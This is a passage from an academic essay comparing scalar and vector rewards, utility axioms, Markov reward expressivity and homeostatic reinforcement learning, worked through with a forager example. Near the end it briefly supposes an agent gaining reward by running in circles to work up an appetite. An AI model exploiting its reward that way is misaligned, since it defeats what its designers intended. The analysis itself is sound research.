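Broome also argued that incomparability and vagueness can't coexist. His *collapsing principle* states, roughly, that if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, but not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose a legal career were truly incomparable with a musical one over some range of legal salaries. Just above that range, it should be vague whether the legal career is better, but false that the musical career is better. The principle then implies that the legal career is better, so the case isn't vague.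 The range of incomparability would therefore need sharp boundaries. Broome finds that incredible and concludes that there is no such range.

*Broome's argument against value incomparability* (Carlson, 2004) calls the principle dubious, and Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a new bronze crown onto a bronze statue. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. It is definitely false that the old bronze is heavier than the statue, but not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the old bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. It is also definitely false that the statue is heavier than the old bronze and the crown together, but not definitely false that it is lighter, so the principle implies that it is lighter. The statue would then have to contain some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd.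 Without the principle, Broome's positive argument fails, though vagueness may still be the best explanation of the hard cases.

Chang offers a test to separate the two. If Jack must sort a borderline bald man into "bald" or "not bald", he may as well toss a coin. Tossing a coin seems the wrong way to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and if Jill disagrees with Jack about that, they have something to argue about. Dorr and colleagues reply by describing a long series of careers, each slightly better than the one before last and hard to compare with its neighbours. At every step it is tempting to deny that one career is good while the next one down isn't. Yet the best career in the series is good and the worst isn't, so "good career" must be vague. Tossing a coin also seems the wrong way to decide where the good careers begin. I think this undermines the test, because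 people can have plenty to argue about even when an evaluative word is vague.

### Comparatives that always give an answer

Dorr and colleagues go further and argue that every comparative in ordinary language is complete, meaning that if each of two things can be compared with anything at all in some respect, one is at least as good as the other in that respect. Much of their evidence comes from inferences that people make without hesitation. For example, people infer that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, Kyle's is better. This inference would fail if the two papers were incomparable, because Taylor's wouldn't be as good as Kyle's, but Kyle's wouldn't be better either.

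Another of their arguments starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. In their example, each musical career in a series pays ten dollars more than the last, and for any two neighbouring careers, some legal career is supposed to be incomparable with both. Some of the musical careers are good and some aren't, so somewhere in the series a good one comes right after one that isn't. If the legal career paired with these two is good, it is better than the lower-paid musical career, and if it isn't good, the higher-paid one is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them. A believer in incomparability could make an exception for this pair, but the same argument applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so they would soon need many exceptions.

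Risberg and Carlson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, defend incomparability against the arguments from this principle. One possible way to resist the principle uses the forager example. Suppose an evening counts as good if it is at least as good as three portions of food. An evening with 3.1 portions is then good. If a trip to the spring is incomparable with three portions, it isn't good by this standard. Yet the trip may also be incomparable with 3.1 portions, so it doesn't follow that 3.1 portions are better. Dorr and colleagues could answer that "good" doesn't work like this in English, and they may be right. But English usage is uncertain evidence about whether an animal or a machine must have complete preferences.

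### Several utility functions that must agree

An agent's preferences can be consistent even if it can't rank every pair of options. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent preferences over gambles that satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, even if those preferences are incomplete. The agent finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. If each gamble has the higher expected value under some function in the set, the agent has no ranking of the two.

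Suppose the forager has two such functions. Both assign a value of 1 to a portion of food, but one assigns 1.2 to a portion of water and the other assigns 2.

| Option | Value if water counts 1.2 | Value if water counts 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring (2 portions of water) | 2.4 | 4 |
| Seeds (3 portions of food) | 3 | 3 |
| Slightly more seeds (3.25 portions) | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Many more seeds (4.5 portions) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

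The two functions rank the spring and the seeds differently, so the forager ranks neither above the other. Adding a quarter of a portion raises the value of the seeds on both functions, but the rankings still differ, which is the pattern in Raz's example. An increase to 4.5 portions is large enough that both functions rank the food above the spring.

The set also changes the result of the gamble test that earlier gave the forager a scale. Suppose the forager can choose either one portion of water for certain or a gamble that yields four portions of food or nothing. If a portion of water counts as 1.2 portions of food, the forager breaks even at a 30% chance of food. If it counts as 2, the forager breaks even at 50%. Between 30% and 50%, the forager has no ranking of the two options. An agent with complete preferences would have a single break-even point, and the width of the gap measures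 how far the forager's preferences fall short of a single exchange rate.

Robert Aumann had shown in 1962 that, under similar assumptions, a single utility function can be consistent with every preference of an agent whose preferences are incomplete. For the forager, counting water as 1.6 gives such a function. But it also scores the spring at 3.2 and the seeds at 3, although the forager doesn't prefer the spring. A designer could therefore give such an agent one reward number without contradicting any of its preferences, but the number would also imply preferences the agent lacks. This doesn't settle whether the gaps in its preferences would expose it to a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

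Raz's incomparability, Parfit's imprecision and Chang's parity all give up completeness, and the same table can represent any of them. For Raz, the disagreement between the columns means that the options have no positive relation. For Parfit, the range from 1.2 to 2 is as precise as the facts about water get. The table represents parity less well, because a gap in a ranking looks the same whether the options are on a par or incomparable, and Chang objects that partial orderings miss this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal for capturing it, in which two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Each column would then be a permissible set of preferences, and one option would be better than another only if everyone were required to prefer it.

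On Broome's view, each column is one way of making "better" precise. Every column ranks all the options, so completeness is true whichever column we use, but it is indeterminate which option comes first. The axioms all hold, though no single number is definitely the right one. If the problem is only ignorance, one column is correct and the forager doesn't know which. Dorr and colleagues' thesis also keeps completeness, but a complete ordering yields one utility number only if the other axioms hold.

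At the extreme, the set could include every positive exchange rate between food and water. The forager would then rank one option above another only if it had at least as much of both goods and more of one. This is close to the principle Hedden and Muñoz call Strong Pareto in *Dimensions of value*, which says that something is better overall if it is better in one dimension and no worse in the others. They defend it as a starting point for relating the dimensions to overall value. The forager would need other principles too, because with this one alone it couldn't rank a thousand portions of food above a single sip of water. We can usually make comparisons that lopsided, as the Talentlessi example shows.

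### Goods that trump other goods

Some people say that safety and food have no common measure when they mean that safety always comes first. That is *trumping*, in which any amount of one good outranks every amount of another. It is nearly the opposite of what Raz described, because it ranks every pair of options. If two options are equally good, adding slightly more of either good to one makes it the better option, so trumping can't explain Raz's two careers.

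Trumping violates continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent who satisfies the others can be described by a list of utilities in order of priority. The agent compares expected values on the first item and looks at the next only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. Mathematicians call this order *lexicographic*.

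Suppose the forager's first number is 1 if it escapes the hawk and 0 if it doesn't, and its second is the size of its meal. A safe small meal is then (1, 2), a safe large meal is (1, 3) and capture is (0, 0). A gamble with a 99.9% chance of the large meal and a 0.1% chance of capture has an expected value of (0.999, 2.997). The safe small meal is better, because 1 is more than 0.999. It is still better if the chance of capture is one in a million. The large meal becomes better only when the risk is exactly zero, so there is no break-even point, which continuity requires.

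A scalar reward can't give safety absolute priority just by making the penalty for capture very large. If the meals are worth 2 and 3 and capture is worth −997, the forager accepts any extra risk below one in a thousand for the larger meal. If capture is worth −999,997, it still accepts any extra risk below one in a million. A large penalty may nevertheless be closer to what most people want, because an animal that accepted no extra risk for food would rarely leave its burrow.

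Griffin also described a milder form of priority, in which enough of one good outranks any amount of another. Chang's example compares the use of one's limbs with eating chocolate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both goods can still be measured on one cardinal scale. Suppose the first bar of chocolate is worth 5 and each further bar half as much as the one before, while the use of a leg is worth 1,000. Any amount of chocolate is then worth less than 10, so nobody with these values would trade a leg for it. But they would accept a risk of just under one in 200 of losing the leg to get the first bar, and their preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

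## The case for keeping rewards separate

An agent can keep its goals apart even if it can always compare them. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argued against Silver and colleagues that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, a list with one number for each goal. A forager would receive (1, 0) for a portion of food and (0, 1) for a portion of water. It would still need a utility function to turn the list into one number when it had to choose, but it could add up the rewards for each goal first. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that if the agent doesn't know the function while it is learning, it can look for a set of policies that are optimal under different versions of the function.

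One argument for keeping rewards separate is that adding them loses information. If food and water count equally, a total of 8 could mean four portions of each or eight of food and no water, and an agent that receives only the total can't tell which. Silver and colleagues treated learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so the scalar problem is the special case. They are right about the lost information, but it counts against the reward hypothesis only if some goal depends on it.

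Separate rewards also make it easier to change an agent's priorities. In one example, an autonomous car learns from a single reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designers have to rewrite the reward and retrain the car, whereas a car that had learned policies for many different weightings could switch policies immediately. That is a good reason for engineers to keep the rewards separate, but it isn't evidence against a common scale, since the car maximises one weighted sum before the price rise and another after it.

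Vamplew and colleagues also think that pursuing a single objective is dangerous, and compare Silver and colleagues' pebble collector to the thought experiment about a machine that consumes everything to make paperclips. An agent with separate rewards could notice an unfamiliar trade-off, such as one created by a parrot loose in an automated factory, and leave the decision to a person. But this argument is about supervising machines, and the person's priorities might still fit on one scale.

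### The policy that no weights select

The simplest way to combine rewards is *linear scalarisation*, which multiplies each goal's total by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the forager has three policies. One brings 10 portions of food and no water, another brings 10 portions of water and no food, and the third brings 4 of each. If food has weight *a* and water has weight *b*, both positive, the policies score 10*a*, 10*b* and 4*a* + 4*b*. The balanced policy never scores highest, because its score is at most eight times the larger weight, while one of the other policies scores ten times that weight.

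A forager that needs both food and water to survive should choose the balanced policy. A *maximin* rule, which maximises the lower of the two totals, selects this policy because its lower total is 4, while the other two policies each have a lower total of 0. On a graph of food against water, the balanced policy lies in a dent below the straight line that joins the other two. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no linear weighting favours a policy in such a dent.

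Maximin can be too strict, since it also ranks (4, 4) above 3.9 portions of food and 100 of water. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) expect this strictness to become a problem with dozens of goals, and they propose softer rules. One rule converts each goal's total *x* to ln(*x* + 1) if it is positive and to 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise, then adds the results. It scores (10, 0) at 2.4, (4, 4) at 3.2 and (3.9, 100) at 6.2, so it favours balance but lets a large gain in water outweigh a small loss of food. On three of four simple test tasks, an agent using this rule learned faster than one using an earlier method based on thresholds, and it performed just as well after training.

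### Combining before or after the average

An agent can apply its utility function to each reward as it arrives, to the total from one run, or to the average total over many runs. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that this choice can change the best policy only if the function is nonlinear. If the forager applied Smith and colleagues' formula to each portion separately, ten portions of food would score 6.9 and four of each would score 5.5, reversing the earlier ranking.

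Totals and averages can differ when chance is involved. If the forager tosses a fair coin to choose between the food-only and water-only policies, its expected totals are (5, 5), but it never collects five of each.

| Policy | Expected totals | Maximin after averaging | Maximin before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Water only | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
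| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

This weakens the usual complaint about linear weighting. If only expected totals matter and the forager can choose between the two lopsided policies by coin toss, linear weighting is right to reject the balanced policy, because the coin toss brings more of both goods on average. Linear weighting still can't make the coin toss the unique best choice, since it ties with both lopsided policies when the weights are equal and scores below one of them otherwise. But if the forager needs food and water on the same evening, it should combine the goals before averaging, and the balanced policy is then best.

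Researchers write the two criteria as *u*(E[G]) and E[*u*(G)], where G is the vector of total rewards, *u* the utility function and E the expected value. The first averages the rewards before combining them, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends it when an agent will follow a policy many times and its average return matters. The second suits choices where each outcome matters by itself. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment with side effects, since each patient cares about their own result, not the average. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this criterion also accounts for risk.

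Ranking policies by the utility of their expected returns can give the opposite order from ranking them by their expected utility. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), the utility function multiplies two returns together. One policy's expected return is 1.5 times the other's for both goals, yet its utility is zero in every episode.

The gap narrows if the agent can store what it gains. Suppose the forager tosses its coin on each of 1,000 evenings and only its final stores matter. The smaller store will then hold about 4,870 portions on average, compared with 4,000 under the balanced policy. The coin toss is better even if the forager combines the goals before averaging, because it combines the final totals rather than each evening's gains.

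### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues studied a designer who wants an agent to follow any policy in an acceptable set. A reward expresses this goal if all the acceptable policies earn the highest return and every other policy earns less. In one of their counterexamples, the agent should stay at its first site forever, but the designer also cares what it would do at a second site that it never reaches. No reward can give different returns to two policies that differ only at the second site. Bowling and colleagues' rule for comparing policies excludes such goals, which is reasonable unless the designer cares about what an agent would do as well as what it does.

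In their other counterexample, adapted earlier to the desert, the forager should eat at one site and drink at the other. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a pair of rewards can express this requirement. Let eating earn (0, 0) and drinking earn (1, −1), with a discount factor of 0.9, and accept a policy if its two returns are at least 2 and −8, so that the return from drinking must lie between 2 and 8. Always drinking gives 10 and always eating gives 0, so both fail. Drinking at only one site gives about 5.3 or 4.7, depending on the site, so both mixed plans pass.

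Miura proves that vector rewards with thresholds can express any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no unacceptable policy takes the same actions in the same states equally often as an acceptable one. The goal about the unreachable site fails this condition, so separate rewards don't help with it. If the forager tosses a coin once to decide between always eating and always drinking, its expected return from drinking is 5. Oddly, this lottery meets the thresholds even though both of its possible outcomes fail them. Miura observes that goals set by thresholds can violate independence.

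Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The problem therefore extends beyond a few contrived examples, although real goals may be more orderly than random sets of policies.

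Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies as the goal does, because a learning algorithm in a complex environment will rarely find the best one. They prove that when a goal combines several rewards, if any single Markov reward reproduces its ranking, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Apart from trivial cases, no single Markov reward can therefore reproduce the rankings given by maximin, strict priority, or maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another. The result depends on requiring a full ranking. If a designer only wants to make one particular policy optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward will do it.

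Rewards are similarly limited in expressing attitudes to risk. Many people would prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe this caution with a utility function that rises less steeply as the total grows. But Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns differ only in their zero and unit. So a designer can't make an agent cautious by finding a second reward whose return is a curved function of the first reward's return.

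Some tree-structured environments, where each state shows how the agent reached it, are an exception. There the designer can give the return any nonlinear shape, but must know the environment in detail, and the reward may not work in other environments.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't share a reward because pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Suppose relief from pain is worth 10 now and loses half its value with each hour of delay, while a meal is worth 6 and loses a tenth. Relief is worth more now, but after an hour's delay it is worth 5 and the meal 5.4. A Markov reward with one fixed discount factor can't produce this reversal unless the agent can see a clock, which lets its reward for relief depend on the time.

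Other goals concern what an agent *could* do, such as Skalse and Abate's example that it should always be able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the rest, but no single reward expresses this goal in every environment.

### A constraint that reverses a preference

A constrained goal maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that such a goal can violate independence. In a desert version of their example, the first reward is food and the second is the change in the forager's water reserve. The forager wants as much food as possible without losing water on average.

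Option B adds one portion of food and removes one portion of water. Option C adds one portion of water and no food. Option A is a fair coin toss between those two results.

| Option | Expected food | Expected change in water | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Equal chance of A or C | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Equal chance of B or C | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The forager prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Bowling and colleagues then mix each option equally with C, and independence requires the forager to prefer the mixture with A. But both mixtures stay within the limit, and the one with B brings more food, so the forager prefers that one instead.

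Maximin fails in the same way if the forager applies it after averaging. The balanced policy ranks above the food-only policy because its minimum is 4 rather than 0. Mixing each equally with the water-only policy gives expected totals of (2, 7) for the balanced mix and (5, 5) for the food-only mix. The minimums are now 2 and 5, so the ranking reverses.

A defender of scalar reward can answer that the constraint is badly chosen because it constrains only the average. Half the time, the mixture of B and C leaves the forager exactly as short of water as B does. The average is sometimes what matters, as when a bus company has an annual fuel budget and may not care if one journey uses more than its share. But the company is then judging outcomes by the whole year, and it can satisfy independence by maximising the expected value of a utility function over annual totals.

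### Adding past rewards to the state

Defenders of scalar reward can also give the agent a record of its past, as in the two-site forager example. In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. If the state includes the first reward, a designer can reward the agent for choosing the opposite.

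Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, worked out when a running total is enough. They add a quantity called *stock* to the state, which consists of the rewards so far plus a starting amount that the designer can choose. Suppose the goal is to maximise the expected value of some function *f* of the final stock. Without discounting, the reward for each step is

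f(stock after the step) − f(stock before the step).

When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving *f* of the final stock minus *f* of the starting stock. Maximising the expected sum is therefore the same as pursuing the original goal. With discounting, the method also rescales the stock at each step.

The stock can be a vector, so the method works for maximin when the minimum is taken before averaging. Suppose the forager has 2 portions of food and 5 of water. Another portion of food raises the smaller total from 2 to 3 and earns a reward of 1. Another portion of water leaves the smaller total at 2 and earns nothing. Over a whole evening, the balanced policy earns 4, while the two lopsided policies and the coin toss between them each earn 0. Maximising the sum of these step-by-step scalar rewards therefore selects the balanced policy, which no fixed weights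 could do.

The same method can make an agent cautious. If *f* equals the total up to 6 and stays at 6 beyond that, a certain 5 scores 5, while an even chance of 11 or nothing scores an average of 3. The method can also make an agent stop at a target. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent whose stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple it collects. If *f* is minus the stock's distance from zero, the agent does best by collecting exactly three apples, or two if its stock starts at −2. They also trained a single agent that could reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong, depending on its starting stock.

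### What the reply covers and what it costs

For undiscounted episodes of limited length, the reply covers maximising the expected value of any function of the totals, as long as the expected rewards stay finite. With discounting, Ávila Pires and colleagues' guarantee is narrower, because the function must have a bounded slope and must rank gambles the same way when every total is multiplied by the discount factor. Maximising the expected value of the smallest total meets both conditions.

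They also prove that no reward based on stock can reproduce a goal that isn't an expected utility. Memory can therefore repair violations of temporal γ-indifference, but not of independence or continuity. Stock-based rewards can't reproduce limits on expected totals, maximin after averaging, strict priority, or the rule that any chance of a negative return is unacceptable, which treats a 1% risk of a loss as no better than a certain loss. Ávila Pires and colleagues can still optimise this last goal in undiscounted episodes of limited length, using a method that tracks the whole distribution of returns instead of a single expected value. An agent also can't tell from past rewards whether it would be able to return to its starting point.

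A reward can sometimes identify the best policy without reproducing the full ranking. Suppose an agent judges a gamble by the average of its worst half of outcomes. It prefers a certain 0, which scores 0, to an even chance of −1 or 2, which scores −1. Mixing each option equally with a certain 2 changes the scores to 0 and 0.5, which reverses the preference and violates the independence axiom. Yet Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that, with the right starting stock, maximising an ordinary expected utility yields the best policy for this goal. A designer who only needs the best policy can therefore use scalar reward for some goals that violate the axioms.

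The extra memory has practical drawbacks. A trained agent can normally work without receiving further rewards, but one that uses its past rewards to choose its actions must keep receiving them, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out. A robot trained in a simulator would need some way to measure its rewards in the real world. Learning also becomes harder, because the forager has to learn what to do for each combination of totals, such as 2 portions of food and 5 of water. According to *AETDICE* (2026), the state needs one extra number for each goal that enters the utility function nonlinearly, and an agent that learns from a fixed dataset needs examples that cover more combinations of past totals. Goals that enter linearly add nothing to the state. Remembering the entire history would be even more demanding, which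 is one reason Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards.

The forager example in the reply also supports part of Vamplew and colleagues' case, because the forager maximises a single number but needs separate totals for food and water to calculate its maximin reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a scalar reward could in theory develop separate internal rewards, but argue that it is more practical to build them in. They acknowledge that this practical advantage doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' hypothesis. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about design when a goal is an expected utility of the totals, and about more than design when a goal violates independence or continuity.

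## The case for set points in place of maxima

A forager that is full gains nothing from another meal and may even harm itself by eating it, yet most of the arguments so far assume that more of a good thing is better. Some psychologists and neuroscientists therefore think that animals steer towards desired states, or set points, such as a certain body temperature or amount of water in the blood. On this view, food is rewarding because it brings the animal closer to a set point, and it stops being rewarding when the animal gets there.

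### Hull's drives

The American psychologist Clark Hull built a general theory of learning on this idea in 1943. In his theory, a departure from a set point creates a need, the need produces a drive, and the animal learns to repeat whatever reduces the drive. *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body* describes how a hungry animal searches for food, eats, and feels less hungry. When the hunger returns, the animal searches again, and eventually the search becomes a habit.

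Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it explained poorly behaviour that meets no present need. Animals eat before they run short of food, and people work for money, which doesn't itself reduce hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, kept Hull's definition of reward as drive reduction and combined it with reinforcement learning. Their agent can learn to value a coin or a lever because drive reduction follows later.

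### Reward as drive reduction

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. Drive is the distance from this point to the set point:

D = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the gaps between each variable and its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how the gaps combine. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

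With *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, drive is the sum of the squared gaps. If the forager is 3 portions short of food and 1 short of water, its drive is 9 + 1 = 10. A portion of food would lower this to 5, and a portion of water to 9.

| Shortage of food, water | Drive | Reward for a portion of food | Reward for a portion of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
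| 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

At first a portion of food is worth five portions of water, then three, then one, so no fixed exchange rate fits the forager's choices. A Markov reward can express them only if the shortages are part of the forager's state. Once the forager has made up its shortage of food, another portion takes it past the set point and earns −1. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the same explanation of why food is punishing to an overfed animal.

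The reward also depends on the size of the meal. If the forager is three portions short, a meal of *k* portions earns 6*k* − *k*². This peaks at 9 for three portions, falls to 0 at six and is negative for anything larger. Keramati and Gutkin contrast this curve with earlier models that multiply the size of the meal by the animal's hunger, in which a larger meal is always worth more. The curve also makes the forager cautious, because two portions for certain earn 8, while an even chance of one or three earns 7 on average.

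When the squares are added, thirst makes no difference to the value of food, which is unrealistic. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. Their model reproduces this when *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the first portion of food is worth 5 to a forager short only of food, but about 2.9 if it is also 3 portions short of water.

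The model also explains why an animal might move away from a set point on purpose. In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

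Suppose the forager is at its set point, will use up 2 portions of food overnight, and can return to its set point at breakfast. If it does nothing before bed, its rewards are 0, then −4, then 4. If it eats one extra portion first, they are −1, 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total return is −0.36 for the first plan and −0.19 for the second. The forager should therefore overeat slightly before bed, which it would not do if it always chose the largest immediate reduction in drive.

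### The reward paradox

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield arrive at set points by a different argument. A program learning to play a video game receives points through a separate channel. An animal receives only observations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the *reward paradox*.

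One reply is that evolution has wired animals to convert certain sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger, but they point out that a hamburger is also worth less to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous before an exam. Reinforcement learning can treat hunger as part of the environment, but they think moods and moral attitudes are harder to treat this way. They also object that reward in the standard models vanishes as soon as the agent receives it, whereas animals store food as fat and people store money in bank accounts.

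Drive reduction explains where reward comes from, because the animal can calculate it by comparing its present state with its set point. Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to set points that people learn, such as financial security or professional status. A student who decides to become a lawyer can compare where she is with where she wants to be, then study for the exams that bring her closer, without having to imagine every possible future and add up its rewards. Juechems and Summerfield liken this to a theory of how honeybees and desert ants find their way home, in which the insect stores a snapshot of its nest and moves to make its view more like the snapshot.

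This is a plausible account of how people pursue a goal they already have. It doesn't help someone hesitating between law and music, because neither career is a set point until she has chosen it. The paradox concerns where reward comes from, so it isn't an objection to reward being scalar. The critic in Barto's description of trial-and-error learning could be inside the animal's head, and the calculation Juechems and Summerfield propose still produces a single number.

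### A maximiser with a ceiling

The forager in these examples maximises a sum of discounted rewards, which seems to make it a heterostat. It also keeps its body near a set point, as a homeostat does. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, under certain conditions, maximising the rewards and staying near the set point lead to the same behaviour.

Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

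(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The forager can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the plan with the largest discounted reward also has the smallest discounted drive. The table compares two orders in which the forager could make up its shortages, again with γ = 0.9.

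| Order | Drive after each portion | Discounted drive | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, food, food, water | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 7.61 | 9.24 |
| Water, food, food, food | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 13.41 | 8.66 |

Keramati and Gutkin's proof assumes that every path ends at the set point, which matters when a life is short. Suppose the forager starts with a drive of 4 and has three steps left. One plan takes its drive to 1, 1 and 2, and another takes it to 3, 2 and 1. The first has less discounted drive (3.52 against 5.61), but the second has more discounted reward (2.71 against 2.19), because the final drive counts for much more than the earlier ones in the sum of rewards.

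An agent whose life has no fixed end avoids this problem. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) proved the equivalence for such an agent in continuous time, provided that its internal variables stay within limits. The agent's body also uses up its stores while it does nothing, whereas the agent in the original model could reach its set point once and stay there forever without acting.

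Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, as they do with stock-based rewards, so the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. A forager that starts with a drive of 10 and ends at its set point earns 10 by any route, even one that nearly kills it. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount at all. But their argument applies only to animals that treat reductions in drive as rewards, which need discounting to tell the two orders in the table apart. A forager that minimised its total drive would prefer the first order, with a total of 8, to the second, with a total of 14, without discounting.

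The agent is therefore a heterostat in form, but its return has a known ceiling. Drive can't fall below zero, so the return can never exceed the drive the agent started with. The forager can't accumulate reward over a lifetime of meals, because each meal only restores what it lost by growing hungry. If a designer rewarded it for eating but didn't penalise it for getting hungry, it could gain reward by running in circles to work up an appetite, much as Abel and Ho's marathon runner could by slowing down and speeding up. The agent can also recognise from zero drive that it can do no better for the moment, whereas Barto and Sutton's extremum search provides no such signal.

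### How much thirst equals how much hunger?

Set points don't remove the need for a common scale. Suppose we measure the forager's water in quarter-portions instead of portions, without changing its body or surroundings. Its shortage of water is now 4, so its drive is 9 + 16 = 25. A full portion of water earns 16 and a portion of food still earns 5, so the forager should drink first, whereas it should eat first when water is measured in portions.

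The choice of units acts as a weight on the water shortage. In the original units, the new drive is the square of the food shortage plus sixteen times the square of the water shortage. Someone has to decide whether that weight should be 1, 16 or something else, which is again the question of the exchange rate between food and water. Hull's *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949* lists "suitable units of quantification" among the things a mathematical theory of behaviour needs, though this refers to the theory as a whole and not to hunger and thirst.

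Researchers who build these agents sometimes deliberately leave out the weights. George Konidaris and Andrew Barto had earlier given an agent a reward that summed its drives, each weighted by a changing priority. Laurencon and colleagues omitted the priorities, partly because this made theoretical results easier to get and partly because their agent learns how much of each resource is available. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, add that real animals work out their priorities without outside help.

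But leaving out the weights amounts to setting them all to 1 in whatever units the designer uses. In the 2024 simulation, the set points for the two resources are 1 and 2. If the agent measures drive as straight-line distance, as in the 2021 paper, having none of the second resource is twice as bad as having none of the first. An agent can learn from experience that water is scarce or far away, but it can't learn how bad thirst is compared with hunger if the drive function already sets this.

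Juechems and Summerfield propose that the brain represents each need on its own dimension and that the animal acts on whichever need is greatest. They tested a related prediction by asking people to keep the animals in a virtual zoo in balance. They contrast their view with the theory that the brain converts all rewards into a common currency. Keeping the dimensions separate only postpones the conversion, because an animal must be able to compare a shortage of water with a shortage of food to find its greatest need.

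### Saccharin, dessert and money

Sheffield, Roby and Campbell showed that saccharin is rewarding even though it has no nutritional value, which shouldn't be the case if reward is the reduction of a need. According to *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation*, a later study found that hungry and well-fed rats pressed a bar for it at similar rates. Such results helped turn psychologists away from Hull's theory. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how incentive theories, in which the attraction of the reward itself motivates the animal, largely replaced drive theories.

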